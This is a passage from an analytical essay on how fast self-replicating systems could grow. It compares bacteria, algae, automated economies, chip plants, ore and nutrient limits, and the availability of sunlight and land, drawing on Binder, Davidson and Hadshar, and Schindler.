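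Bacteria have much shorter payback times than solar panels mainly because they use far more power per kilogram, not because they take much less energy to build. Mehta and Kondev estimate that building a bacterium takes about 10,000 joules per gram of dry mass (10 MJ per kilogram). Making steel takes about 13 MJ per kilogram and aluminium about 76. To double in 20 minutes, *E. coli* has to use about 5,800 watts per kilogram of dry mass, whereas an ordinary solar panel delivers around 4 watts per kilogram, averaged over day and night. The bacterium can use this much power because it lives in food, which contains energy that another organism has already collected. The algae in the table, which have to collect their own light, take hours.

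### A two-sector economy

Building solar panels takes machinery as well as energy, and making the machinery also takes energy. The von Neumann growth rate accounts for these mutual needs.

Imagine an economy with two kinds of plant. A machine works produces 100 tonnes of machinery a year, and a power station produces 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. Building new plants uses up both products:

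| To build one | Machinery | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Machine works | 100 tonnes | 50 GWh |
| Power station | 200 tonnes | 100 GWh |

A machine works can produce enough machinery to equip another machine works in one year, and a power station can generate enough electricity to build another power station in the same time. Considered alone, each would allow a growth rate of 1 per year, but the machine works must also equip the power stations, which also have to power the machine works.

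Suppose the economy has 200 machine works and 100 power stations, which together produce 20,000 tonnes of machinery and 10,000 GWh a year. Building 100 more machine works takes 10,000 tonnes and 5,000 GWh, and building 50 more power stations takes the same amounts. This uses the whole year's output and increases the number of each kind of plant by half. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.5 a year, half the rate implied by either payback time. If new plants start work as soon as they are ready, the economy doubles every 1.4 years.

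The ratio of machine works to power stations also affects growth. With 100 machine works and 200 power stations, the economy would produce only 10,000 tonnes of machinery. If it kept that ratio, it could grow by just 20% a year and would waste three-quarters of its electricity. It would do better to build only machine works until it had two for every power station. A real economy would have to make a similar adjustment before it could grow at its maximum rate.

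The same calculation works for any number of sectors. It starts with how much of each product every sector needs per unit of output, both as supplies and as equipment, and finds the mix of sectors in which all can grow at one common rate with nothing left over. That rate comes from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these requirements. No sector's payback time can be longer than the inverse of the common rate, so one sector with a very long payback time is enough to slow the growth of all the others.

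### The calculation for the American economy

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to the United States. It uses the 2017 edition of the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, which cover 398 sectors. It adds official figures for each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast they wear out, and how fully factories use them. It also includes roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants, which raise the total stock of capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

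Binder then assumed that machines could do every job, but that production methods would otherwise stay the same. A humanoid robot with a $30,000 body replaces each physical worker. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, such a robot would produce about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Computers in data centres do the thinking. The amount of computing needed to match a human brain is very uncertain, but on a middle estimate, one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers.

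The table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time. In the first column, factories run day and night but stop for maintenance and to let equipment cool. In the second column, they never stop, which is a theoretical maximum.

| Assumptions so far | With stops: growth per year (doubling time) | Without stops: growth per year (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
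| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |

Binder expects a fully automated economy to fall between the two final figures if nobody consumes any of its output. Consumption would slow it down.

The cost of replacing workers has surprisingly little effect on the growth rate. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate with stops would be 0.46 before the last two adjustments, a doubling time of 18 months. Most of the economy's effort would go into building factories and machinery. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, while robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%.

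Construction delays matter more. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders do not use all the materials on the first day. Binder assumes an average effective delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the effective delay for buildings were two years instead, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for equipment. The economy would still double in about 17 months.

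The result does not depend heavily on American data either. A rougher calculation for other rich countries gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable.

Energy is a weaker part of the estimate. The final figures allow for more expensive mining and a partial move away from fossil fuels, but Binder also calculated growth for an economy run entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate with stops was 0.45, a doubling time of 18 months, before any construction delays. Four hours of storage would also not power a factory overnight. So an economy that gave up fossil fuels with present methods would probably take longer than 14 months to double.

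Other changes could speed up growth. An economy that doubles every year will grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine does nearly all its work when it is a negligible part of the economy. Cheaper, less durable equipment would be a better investment. A fully automated economy could also do without offices, staff canteens and drivers' cabs. It could return to some older production methods too, because manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which makes sense only when labour is expensive. In the US tables, the von Neumann growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. With these changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, though the size of each gain is uncertain.

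All of this describes what an automated economy could do at its best. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's own claim is also conditional. Present-day America has too many services and too little heavy industry for the fastest growth, and Binder expects correcting this balance alone to take several years.

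### Solar power that doubles in weeks

In an economy that ran on today's solar panels, electricity would be the slowest sector. Binder puts its payback time at 1.6 years, compared with about a month for machine tools. Binder therefore asked how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build if engineers designed it to multiply rather than to last.

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel protects it from decades of weather, but Binder's panel needs to last only one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, rolls out over the ground and is held down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of panel would take about 4 MJ. It would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would generate the energy used to make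 it in a little over a day.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panel does. With cables, power converters, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. If factories took no energy to build and panels could be made instantly, the system could double in a week.

The factories that make the panels need energy too, and this matters more when growth is fast. In an economy that grows by 10% a day, the average machine is ten days old. A smelter may be able to run for years, but its first ten days of output have to make up for most of the energy used to build it. Once Binder includes the factories and the time needed to process materials and build plants, the doubling time rises to 16 days. Versions with shorter lines or no batteries have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, and transport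 delays could extend this to about a month.

This limit covers only energy production, not the equipment for making complex products such as robots, vehicles and computer chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. When Binder made energy free in a model of today's industry, the economy's growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools, steel and other equipment then limited growth to one doubling every five or six months. Fast solar power would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to doubling in weeks.

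The design also relies on parts that nobody has proved at scale. Perovskite panels of this kind have worked in the laboratory, but a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder used AI to help design the components and estimate how light the factories could be. Some of those factories offset the energy used to build them two or three times as fast as the corresponding American industries do now.

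Storage and transmission would matter less for a microscopic replicator that used energy where it collected it. For such a machine, Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days based on energy limits alone. Algae already double in hours, although they do not supply electricity to other users.

### Robots, flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar starting speed with a shorter analysis in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Both of their methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it.

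The first compares the value of manufacturing equipment with what it produces. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, which cannot be right for an economy with tens of trillions of dollars in capital, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value went into new capital, it would equal the existing stock after about two years. Davidson and Hadshar call this the doubling time, though continuous reinvestment would multiply it by 0.693, to 1.4 years. They expect the cost of labour and of faster construction to slow growth, and round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to speed it up. Their final estimate is one year or less.

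The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour could do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the robot's maker already has a factory. If the number of robots doubled every few months, makers would have to keep building new factories quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. When they remove the cost of human thinking from the robot's price, the estimate falls to about one year. They trust this method less than the first, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of initial doubling times, "on the order of a few years".

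These results agree with Binder's, but the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would give. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and all three calculations start from the value of today's equipment and output. Binder's is the most informative because it follows each industry's purchases through the whole supply chain.

To estimate how fast robots might eventually multiply, Davidson and Hadshar compare them to animals. They exclude bacteria as too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and respond to what they sense, and their populations can double in days. Rats are stronger and smarter, and rat populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on how fast robots could reproduce.

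Flies have sensors, muscles and a brain, yet they multiply very quickly, so complexity alone need not make copying slow. A population of replicators can also double in less time than it takes to complete one copy. If each female fly leaves 100 daughters after two weeks, the population doubles about every two days.

But other organisms do much of a fly's chemistry. The fly feeds on yeast and rotting fruit, which already contain amino acids, fats and vitamins, and its population can double in days only while that food lasts. A robot industry has to start with ore and sunlight. A fairer comparison would include the yeast, the fruit trees and everything else that supplies the flies, and a fruit tree takes years to grow. Abner and colleagues' model cell slowed by more than half when it had to make its own building blocks, and an industry must make much more than that for itself.

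Flies also make only more flies. Their bodies consist of materials that enzymes can assemble in water at room temperature, whereas chips require purified silicon and steel requires furnaces. We therefore can't infer from a fly's growth rate how long it takes to make chips or steel.

Davidson and Hadshar answer that machines could first multiply as simple replicators and later switch, by instinct or on instructions from an AI, to building more complicated equipment. How fast they multiplied would then not depend on how hard the final product is to make. This works only if the simple replicators don't need chips or anything else that a slow industry produces. A microscopic replicator made from common elements might meet that condition, and the fly is a useful comparison for it. A humanoid robot does not meet it, however quickly other robots can assemble it, because its computer needs chips.

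### Slow chip plants

Chip manufacturing is the strongest specific reason to doubt that an industry could double every year. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at one of Samsung's American plants guesses that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, production of advanced chips would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%. At the faster rate, production would take a little over four years to double. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would add almost nothing to this growth.

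An advanced chip plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and each takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of processing steps. Engineers have to run real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again, because a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350. Getting a new process to work reliably has taken one to two years. AI can analyse the defects faster, but engineers still have to wait for the wafers. Robots would not help much, because the plants are already highly automated and training more technicians takes only months.

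One reply is that building more plants at once can offset a long construction time, as a fly offsets slow development by laying many eggs. If plants take three years to build and the number of plants is to double every year, seven must be under construction for every one operating. That ties up a lot of equipment, but chips are a small part of the economy. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5% of output, so the economy could devote several times as much to chips without slowing down much. When Binder later gave each industry its own construction time and added a delay for starting up chip plants, the overall growth rate hardly changed.

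This reply works better for the later doublings than for the first. Today's suppliers cannot make enough lithography machines for seven plants at once. They would have to expand first, as would the firms that make their lenses and lasers. Binder's industry categories are also broad enough to hide a very slow supplier, as Binder has acknowledged. Older types of chip would be easier to produce in large numbers because they do not require ASML's most advanced machines, though they would use more power for the same work.

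How much chips matter also depends on how much computing a robot needs. Binder's estimates of that need span a factor of 10,000. At ten times the middle estimate, chips are still affordable, but at a thousand times, chipmaking would become one of the largest industries in the economy and its delays would matter more.

The engineer also forecasts just two or three years of growth from today's plants and suppliers, while Binder describes a later period, when the economy has already rearranged itself to grow as fast as possible. Both could be right if chip production rises slowly at first and speeds up once its suppliers have expanded.

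### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. One reason is that when machines make some products cheaply, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever machines cannot make. Farming once employed most workers in rich countries. Its productivity has since risen enormously, and food is now such a small part of spending that doubling productivity again would add little to national income. If AI automated everything except teaching, nursing and a few other services, those services could dominate the economy and limit the growth of total income to their own rate.

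This is a good argument about national income, but it applies less well to a self-replicating industry. Binder's calculation leaves out consumer goods and services because a steelworks does not need them to make steel. The number of steelworks could double every year even if a haircut took as long as it does now, and measured national income might then grow much more slowly than the amount of machinery.

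The argument does apply fully to any task inside the chain of production. If only people can repair a pump that every chemical plant needs, their labour is an import and caps growth as any other import would. Binder accepts this, and treats the economists' forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation will not happen. So the disagreement is about what machines will be able to do, and growth calculations that assume full automation cannot settle it.

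### Falling research productivity

Technology has been getting harder to improve. Economists find that many industries need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. Automated industry could eventually face the same difficulty even if AI did the research.

The objection applies to Davidson and Hadshar's expectation that doubling times would shrink from about a year to weeks or days. It would not change Binder's doubling times of 9 to 14 months, because they assume no improvement beyond automation itself. Copies of today's factories can make more copies without any new ideas.

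They base this on past cost reductions. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and estimates for individual industries mostly range from one doubling to ten. If robots followed the average, and cheaper robots could multiply proportionally faster, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total time could never exceed six years, however many doublings followed.

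Doubling times cannot keep shrinking indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar consider a billionfold increase in humanoid robots, from about 100,000 to a rough maximum for the Earth. By the end, their average rate of improvement would give doubling times of a few hours, and their most optimistic rate less than a second. They treat the speed at which flies and rats reproduce as the more realistic limit. They also point out that if factories or other essential equipment improve more slowly than robots, that equipment could slow the growth of everything else.

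A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling per year with no improvement in technology. If costs halved every ten doublings, which is at the slow end of the range for individual industries, it would take 17.5 years.

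## Nutrients and raw materials

Each doubling of a population takes as much new material as all its earlier growth combined. A billion-tonne industry needs another billion tonnes for its next doubling and two billion for the one after, in the right mix of elements.

### Liebig's law and the Monod equation

In the 1840s the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the rule that a crop's yield depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the crop's needs. Ecologists call this *Liebig's law of the minimum*. To apply it to a population, they divide the available amount of each nutrient by the amount one individual contains. The smallest result is the maximum population the place can support.

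Algae contain roughly 41 grams of carbon and 7 grams of nitrogen for every gram of phosphorus. Suppose that a litre of lake water holds 1,000 micrograms of carbon, 140 of nitrogen and 10 of phosphorus. The carbon is enough for algae containing 24 micrograms of phosphorus, and the nitrogen is enough for algae containing 20, but the water holds only 10. Growth stops when the algae have taken up all the phosphorus, with half the nitrogen left over. Doubling the phosphorus would double the algae, but doubling it again would add nothing because the nitrogen would run out first.

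A shortage also slows growth before it stops it. In the 1940s the French biologist Jacques Monod found that the growth rate of bacteria rises with the concentration S of the limiting nutrient and then levels off:

growth rate = maximum rate × S/(Kₛ + S).

Kₛ is the nutrient concentration at which growth is half its maximum rate. An alga with a maximum rate of 1 per day and a Kₛ of 2 micrograms of phosphorus per litre would grow at 0.9 per day when the water holds 18 micrograms per litre, at 0.5 when it holds 2, and at 0.09 when it holds 0.2. If sinking and grazing remove algae at a rate of 0.1 per day, the population stops growing when about 0.22 micrograms per litre remains in the water.

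The same curve describes any replicator that has to gather material and then process it, and it applies to a copper mine and smelter as well as to a cell. Suppose processing takes *a* days and gathering takes *b*/*S* days, since a thinner supply takes longer to collect. The whole job then takes *a* + *b*/*S* days, so the rate is 1/(*a* + *b*/*S*), or (1/*a*) × *S*/(*b*/*a* + *S*). This is Monod's equation with *K*ₛ equal to *b*/*a*, the concentration at which gathering takes as long as processing.

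### A divided lake

In the early 1970s scientists and legislators were arguing over whether phosphorus from detergents and sewage caused the algal blooms that were spoiling many lakes. Schindler (1974), in *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes*, tested this on Lake 226 in north-western Ontario. The researchers sealed a vinyl curtain across the shallow neck between the lake's two similar basins. From late May 1973 they added equal amounts of nitrogen and carbon to both basins every week, and phosphorus to only one. By early September a bloom of blue-green algae covered the basin with phosphorus, while the algae in the other basin had changed little. The basin with the bloom received 0.59 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, along with 3.16 grams of nitrogen and 6.05 of carbon.

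The contrast between the basins became less clear over time. *Phytoplankton Community Responses to Nutrient Addition in Lake 226, Experimental Lakes Area* reports that over eight years the algae increased four to eight times in the basin with phosphorus and two to four times in the other. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, blames leaks in the curtain and a forest fire that washed extra phosphorus into the lake. Lake 304 provides a better check. The team added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon to it for two years, then continued with only nitrogen and carbon. Within a year, its algae fell almost to their original level.

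Nearby Lake 227 shows that one element can limit how fast a population grows while another limits its final size. The water held very little carbon, and Schindler (2008) reports that this slowed photosynthesis for most of each summer. The algae still multiplied until they ran out of phosphorus, because carbon dioxide kept entering the water from the air.

Researchers have added only phosphorus to Lake 227 since 1990, according to *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series*. Some blue-green algae can take nitrogen from the air, and the lake has built up a stock of it over the years. Schindler points out that testing bottles of the water for a few days in midsummer would show an extreme nitrogen shortage, even though phosphorus controls algal growth in the long run. In some shallow lakes, however, nitrogen escapes faster than algae can replace it. The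 element in short supply at a given time may therefore not be the one that limits growth overall. Similarly, a high metal price may be due only to a shortage of mines.

### Iron in the ocean

Large parts of the Southern Ocean and the Pacific have plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but few algae. The oceanographer John Martin proposed that these waters lack iron. Iron makes up nearly 6% of the continental crust, but *Iron (III) emissions from seawater desalination plants* explains that in seawater it reacts with oxygen and turns into a form that barely dissolves.

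*Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) reviews 13 attempts between 1993 and 2009 to test Martin's idea at sea. In the first, a ship released 450 kilograms of iron over 64 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific. One of the largest used four tonnes over 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Most teams added a tracer gas to follow the patch as it drifted, and they watched it for 10 to 40 days.

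The first response was smaller than expected, but together the experiments showed that iron can greatly increase the growth of algae. *Response of bacterioplankton to iron fertilization of the Southern Ocean, Antarctica* found more than three times as much chlorophyll in a fertilised patch as at an unfertilised station. Blooms are also larger where iron is supplied naturally. *Hydrothermal vents trigger massive phytoplankton blooms in the Southern Ocean* gives an average bloom of 98 milligrams of chlorophyll per square metre downstream of islands that supply iron, compared with 42 in iron-poor water. A little iron is enough because algae need only about one atom of it for every 100,000 atoms of carbon.

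A trial lasting a few weeks in a small patch of ocean cannot show how large a population the extra iron would eventually support. In *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, Buesseler, Morris and colleagues (2026) call for trials of about 1,000 square kilometres that last more than three to six months. Other nutrients may run short at the same time as iron. *Short-term acidification promotes diverse iron acquisition and conservation mechanisms in upwelling-associated phytoplankton* describes one test in which chlorophyll rose only when researchers added iron and nitrate together.

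### Life's fixed recipe

Algae cannot replace phosphorus with another element when it runs short. Phosphorus holds the backbone of DNA and RNA together, and cells also use it in their membranes and to carry energy. Every protein contains nitrogen. An enzyme's shape fits particular atoms, and replacing an element throughout a cell would mean changing thousands of molecules at once. Evolution mostly changes one or a few at a time. Schindler notes that the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in plankton stays fairly close to a standard value even when the nutrient supply varies widely.

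Certain algae replace an iron-containing protein with an iron-free one when iron is scarce, and some can make part of their membranes with sulphur instead of phosphorus. These substitutions reduce the algae's need for iron or phosphorus but don't eliminate it.

Living things cope with scarce nutrients mainly by recycling them. In Lake Victoria, algae that take nitrogen from the air supply 70% of the new nitrogen that enters the lake each year, but only 20% of the nitrogen the plankton need each day. Most of the daily supply has already passed through other organisms. Recycling can sustain a population almost indefinitely, but it does not let the population grow, because a phosphorus atom in one living cell is not available to build another.

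### Copper

Researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimated in 2020 that everything people had built and were still using weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly as much as the dry mass of all living things. The human-made total had been doubling about every 20 years. Most of it is concrete, gravel and brick, whose ingredients are common almost everywhere. Metals make up only a few per cent, but some are much harder to find.

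Copper is one of the most important of these because nearly all electrical equipment contains it. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the US Geological Survey's figures. Mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025. Reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today, hold 980 million tonnes. Identified deposits of all kinds hold about 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists expect to find another 3.5 billion.

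At the present rate, the reserves would last 43 years. If mines doubled their output every year, they would exhaust the reserves in the sixth year and all 5 billion tonnes in the eighth.

Costs would rise well before then. Miners take the richest ore first, and the average grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. At half the grade, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. In Chile, grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, while mines' energy use rose by 46%. Binder, whose growth calculations appear in the previous section, estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of copper would require as the economy grew with today's methods.

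| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row looks optimistic. Binder assumes that nearly all the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined are still in use, so an economy ten times as large would need about 7.2 billion tonnes more, which exceeds everything the Geological Survey expects miners to find. A fivefold economy would need 3.2 billion tonnes more, which is possible only if miners find many of the undiscovered deposits.

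A tenfold economy would also come close to what geologists call the *mineralogical barrier*. In ordinary copper ore, the metal sits in separate grains of sulphide minerals, so a mill can crush the rock and send only those grains to the smelter. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, explains that below a grade of about 0.1%, copper forms few such grains. Instead, its atoms are scattered through common minerals such as mica, where they replace other atoms. To get them out, a plant has to break down the mineral itself.

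Skinner expresses the energy needed to produce a kilogram of copper as an equivalent amount of coal. Typical ore, with 0.7% copper, requires about 4 kilograms of coal, and sulphide ore with 0.1% requires 19. Copper scattered through mica at the same 0.1% would require 188 kilograms, and common rock with 0.01% would require 1,866. These are rough estimates extrapolated from the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay, and Skinner thinks they are more likely to be too low than too high.

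The barrier is therefore a very steep rise in the energy needed to extract scarce metals once ores run out, but the remaining supply is enormous. Ore minerals hold only 0.001% to 0.01% of a scarce metal's total in the crust. On Skinner's figures, producing today's 23 million tonnes of copper a year from rock containing 0.01% copper would take about twice the world's current total energy use. An industry with a hundred times as much energy as the world now uses could do this. Nodules on the deep-sea floor, some with more than 1% copper, could delay the need to mine such rock. The richest known field holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, or ten years' supply at the current rate.

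### Iron and aluminium

Iron reserves would not last much longer than copper reserves. According to *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), mines produce 1.6 billion tonnes of iron a year and reserves hold 87 billion, enough for 54 years at that rate. If output doubled annually, the reserves would run out in the sixth year and the known resources of 260 billion tonnes in the eighth, the same years as for copper.

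Iron is so common that it forms its own minerals in ordinary rock, so there is no barrier to cross. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, and Binder estimates that mining for an economy ten times as large would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as it does now.

Aluminium makes up 8% of the crust. Its usual ore is bauxite, and Merrill (2026), in *Bauxite and Alumina*, puts reserves at 29 billion tonnes. It takes four tonnes of dried bauxite to make one of aluminium, so the reserves would last nearly a century at the 2025 production rate of 74 million tonnes a year (USGS, *Aluminum*, 2026). After that, producers could turn to clay and other materials, whose supply Merrill calls "essentially inexhaustible". The main difficulty with aluminium is the electricity needed to smelt it, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Smelting already uses 3 or 4% of the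 electricity the world generates.

### Solar panels and oil

Binder's fast-growing solar power system, with thin plastic panels designed to last a year, depends on several scarcer elements. The table compares the amounts it would need with known reserves, in millions of tonnes. The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts (TW) of power, and covering all land with these panels would provide about 6,000 TW.

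| Element | Needed for 18 TW | Needed to cover all land | Reserves | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, ingredients of the panels' light-absorbing layer, would run short within two doublings. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it costs more to extract. Nobody has a comparable source of caesium, but Binder thinks panels without it should be possible. Copper would last for almost six doublings. These figures cover building the system only once. Panels that last a year would need the same materials again the following year unless the industry recycled them.

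Oil poses a different problem because burning it destroys it. People have already extracted about half of the roughly 3,100 billion recoverable barrels. Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of factories and equipment by present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion more. That is possible, but it would use about half to two-thirds of what remains, and extracting each barrel would take roughly twice as much equipment as it does now. An economy five times today's size would need at least 2,500 billion barrels, and only 1,500 billion are left. Natural gas would run short if the economy grew to about eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would release a vast amount of carbon dioxide.

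In Binder's model, costlier mining and energy slow growth moderately, and oil and gas account for most of the slowdown. Realistic cost increases for metals alone lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of what it takes to build an economy. Running out of oil could force a switch to solar power and batteries, which in the model lengthens the doubling time to about a year and a half but does not stop growth.

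### Changing the recipe

Skinner called metals "the enzymes of industry". The comparison fits a finished machine, which will not run without the materials its designers chose. But engineers can redesign the machine to use other materials, whereas an alga cannot redesign its DNA. This is the main reason to expect Liebig's law to limit an industry less than it limits life.

Aluminium, for example, can replace copper in many electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness of wire but is only a third as dense, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current has 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in most factories. Flanagan also lists optical fibre as a substitute in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes. If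 copper became very expensive, industry would therefore keep it for the few uses where size matters most.

Other substitutions have larger drawbacks. The strongest magnets for hot motors contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals in fixed proportions. For each tonne of dysprosium, a growing industry might have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of unwanted material. Ferrite is a cheap alternative, but it stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy for its size, so the motors would be larger and heavier. Iridium is rarer still. Mines produce seven or eight tonnes a year, and one common type of equipment for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. A year's supply would be enough for about 20 gigawatts, though another type of equipment doesn't need iridium.

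Changing a design also takes time. If engineers need five years to develop a substitute and rebuild factories to use it, an industry that doubles annually will have grown 32-fold in the meantime, so they would have to start long before the shortage. Geological surveys make this possible, and AI might shorten the work, but a fast-growing industry would have to make many such changes at once.

Recycling is important in a lake, but it would help machines very little during rapid growth. Scrap comes from machines built one machine lifetime earlier, when the industry was smaller. If machines last ten years and the industry doubles every year, perfect recycling supplies only a thousandth of the material it needs. With 3% annual growth and machines that last 30 years, recycling could supply about 40%. Scrap now provides about 30% of the American copper supply, but most of that is factory offcuts,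 and discarded products provide only about 5%. Recycling would become essential once growth had stopped, as it is for the plankton.

### Probes and microscopic replicators

An industry on Earth can get materials from anywhere on the planet, such as copper from Chile. A von Neumann probe can use only what is within reach of its landing site, so the best design would use few elements, as the lunar factory's did.

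Good ore may also be much rarer away from Earth. Skinner notes that many mineral deposits formed when hot water circulated through the top few kilometres of the crust and left metals behind. A dry moon or asteroid has had little or no such circulation, so a probe that needed copper might have to extract it from ordinary rock, beyond the mineralogical barrier. Some asteroids are largely metallic iron and nickel, which would suit a probe that needed mainly those metals. A probe with a capable AI could carry several designs and choose among them, but it would still have to make its first copy with the equipment it brought.

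A microscopic self-replicating machine, like an alga, cannot mine and has to wait for atoms to drift to it. In still water, a sphere of radius a can collect at most 4πDaC atoms a second, where C is the number of atoms per unit of volume and D measures how fast they diffuse. For a sphere one micrometre across in iron-poor seawater, the limit is about 190 iron atoms a second. If a machine of that size were 1% iron, it would contain roughly 100 million iron atoms, so it would need about a week to collect enough for one copy, however fast it could assemble them.

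Designers could avoid this limit by leaving out iron. Dissolved carbon is tens of millions of times as common as iron in seawater, and a replicator made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen would find its main ingredients nearly everywhere. But designers would have to choose that composition in advance. A device with room for only one set of molecular tools could not switch to a different set when an element ran out, and every copy would need the same elements.

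## Sunlight, land and waste heat

A replicator needs energy as well as materials to copy itself. A growing population can use up stocks such as ore and coal faster and faster, but sunlight arrives at a steady rate. In *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints*, Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026) argue that what the Earth can sustain in the long run depends on such rates, including the power available per square metre, as well as on total quantities.

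### The energy budget of life

About 174,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects 30% of this and absorbs the other 122,000 TW, some of it in the air. Roughly half of the 174,000 TW reaches the surface.

Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria use about 140 TW to build new tissue, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which relies on estimates from the 1990s. That is less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the surface, but seven times the 20 TW that people use.

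Plants on an average square metre of land add 0.43 kilograms of carbon in new growth each year, which stores energy at a rate of about half a watt. The ocean figure is less than 0.2 watts per square metre. Binder's thin plastic solar panel would deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, or about 80 times as much as the land plants. This comparison slightly overstates the panel's advantage, because the plants' half watt has already gone into leaves and roots, while the panel's electricity still has to run the mines and factories that make another panel.

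Plants store so little of the energy in sunlight partly because they can use only some wavelengths and burn much of the energy they capture to stay alive. They also stop growing when they are cold or short of water or nutrients, so light often isn't what limits their growth.

Plants that have everything else they need eventually run out of light. Duckweed, which floats on ponds, can double every couple of days until it covers the surface. After that, new plants shade the old ones and the total light captured each day stays the same, so exponential growth ends.

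### Covering the land

A solar-powered industry would face the same limit as the duckweed. Binder's panels would provide about 6,000 TW if they covered all the Earth's land. Freitas reached the same total by assuming eight hours of strong sunlight a day and panels that convert 30% of it. Since 6,000 TW is 300 times what people use now, the industry could double its energy use about eight times before it ran out of land. Short payback times would let it reach that limit sooner without raising it.

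Nobody would want to cover every farm and forest, but sparing some land would rule out few doublings. Covering half the land would still allow seven, compared with eight for all of it. The Sahara alone could supply about 360 TW, which is four doublings from today. Adding floating panels on all the oceans would allow fewer than two doublings beyond the eight from land, and capturing all the sunlight that reaches the planet would take only 13 doublings from today.

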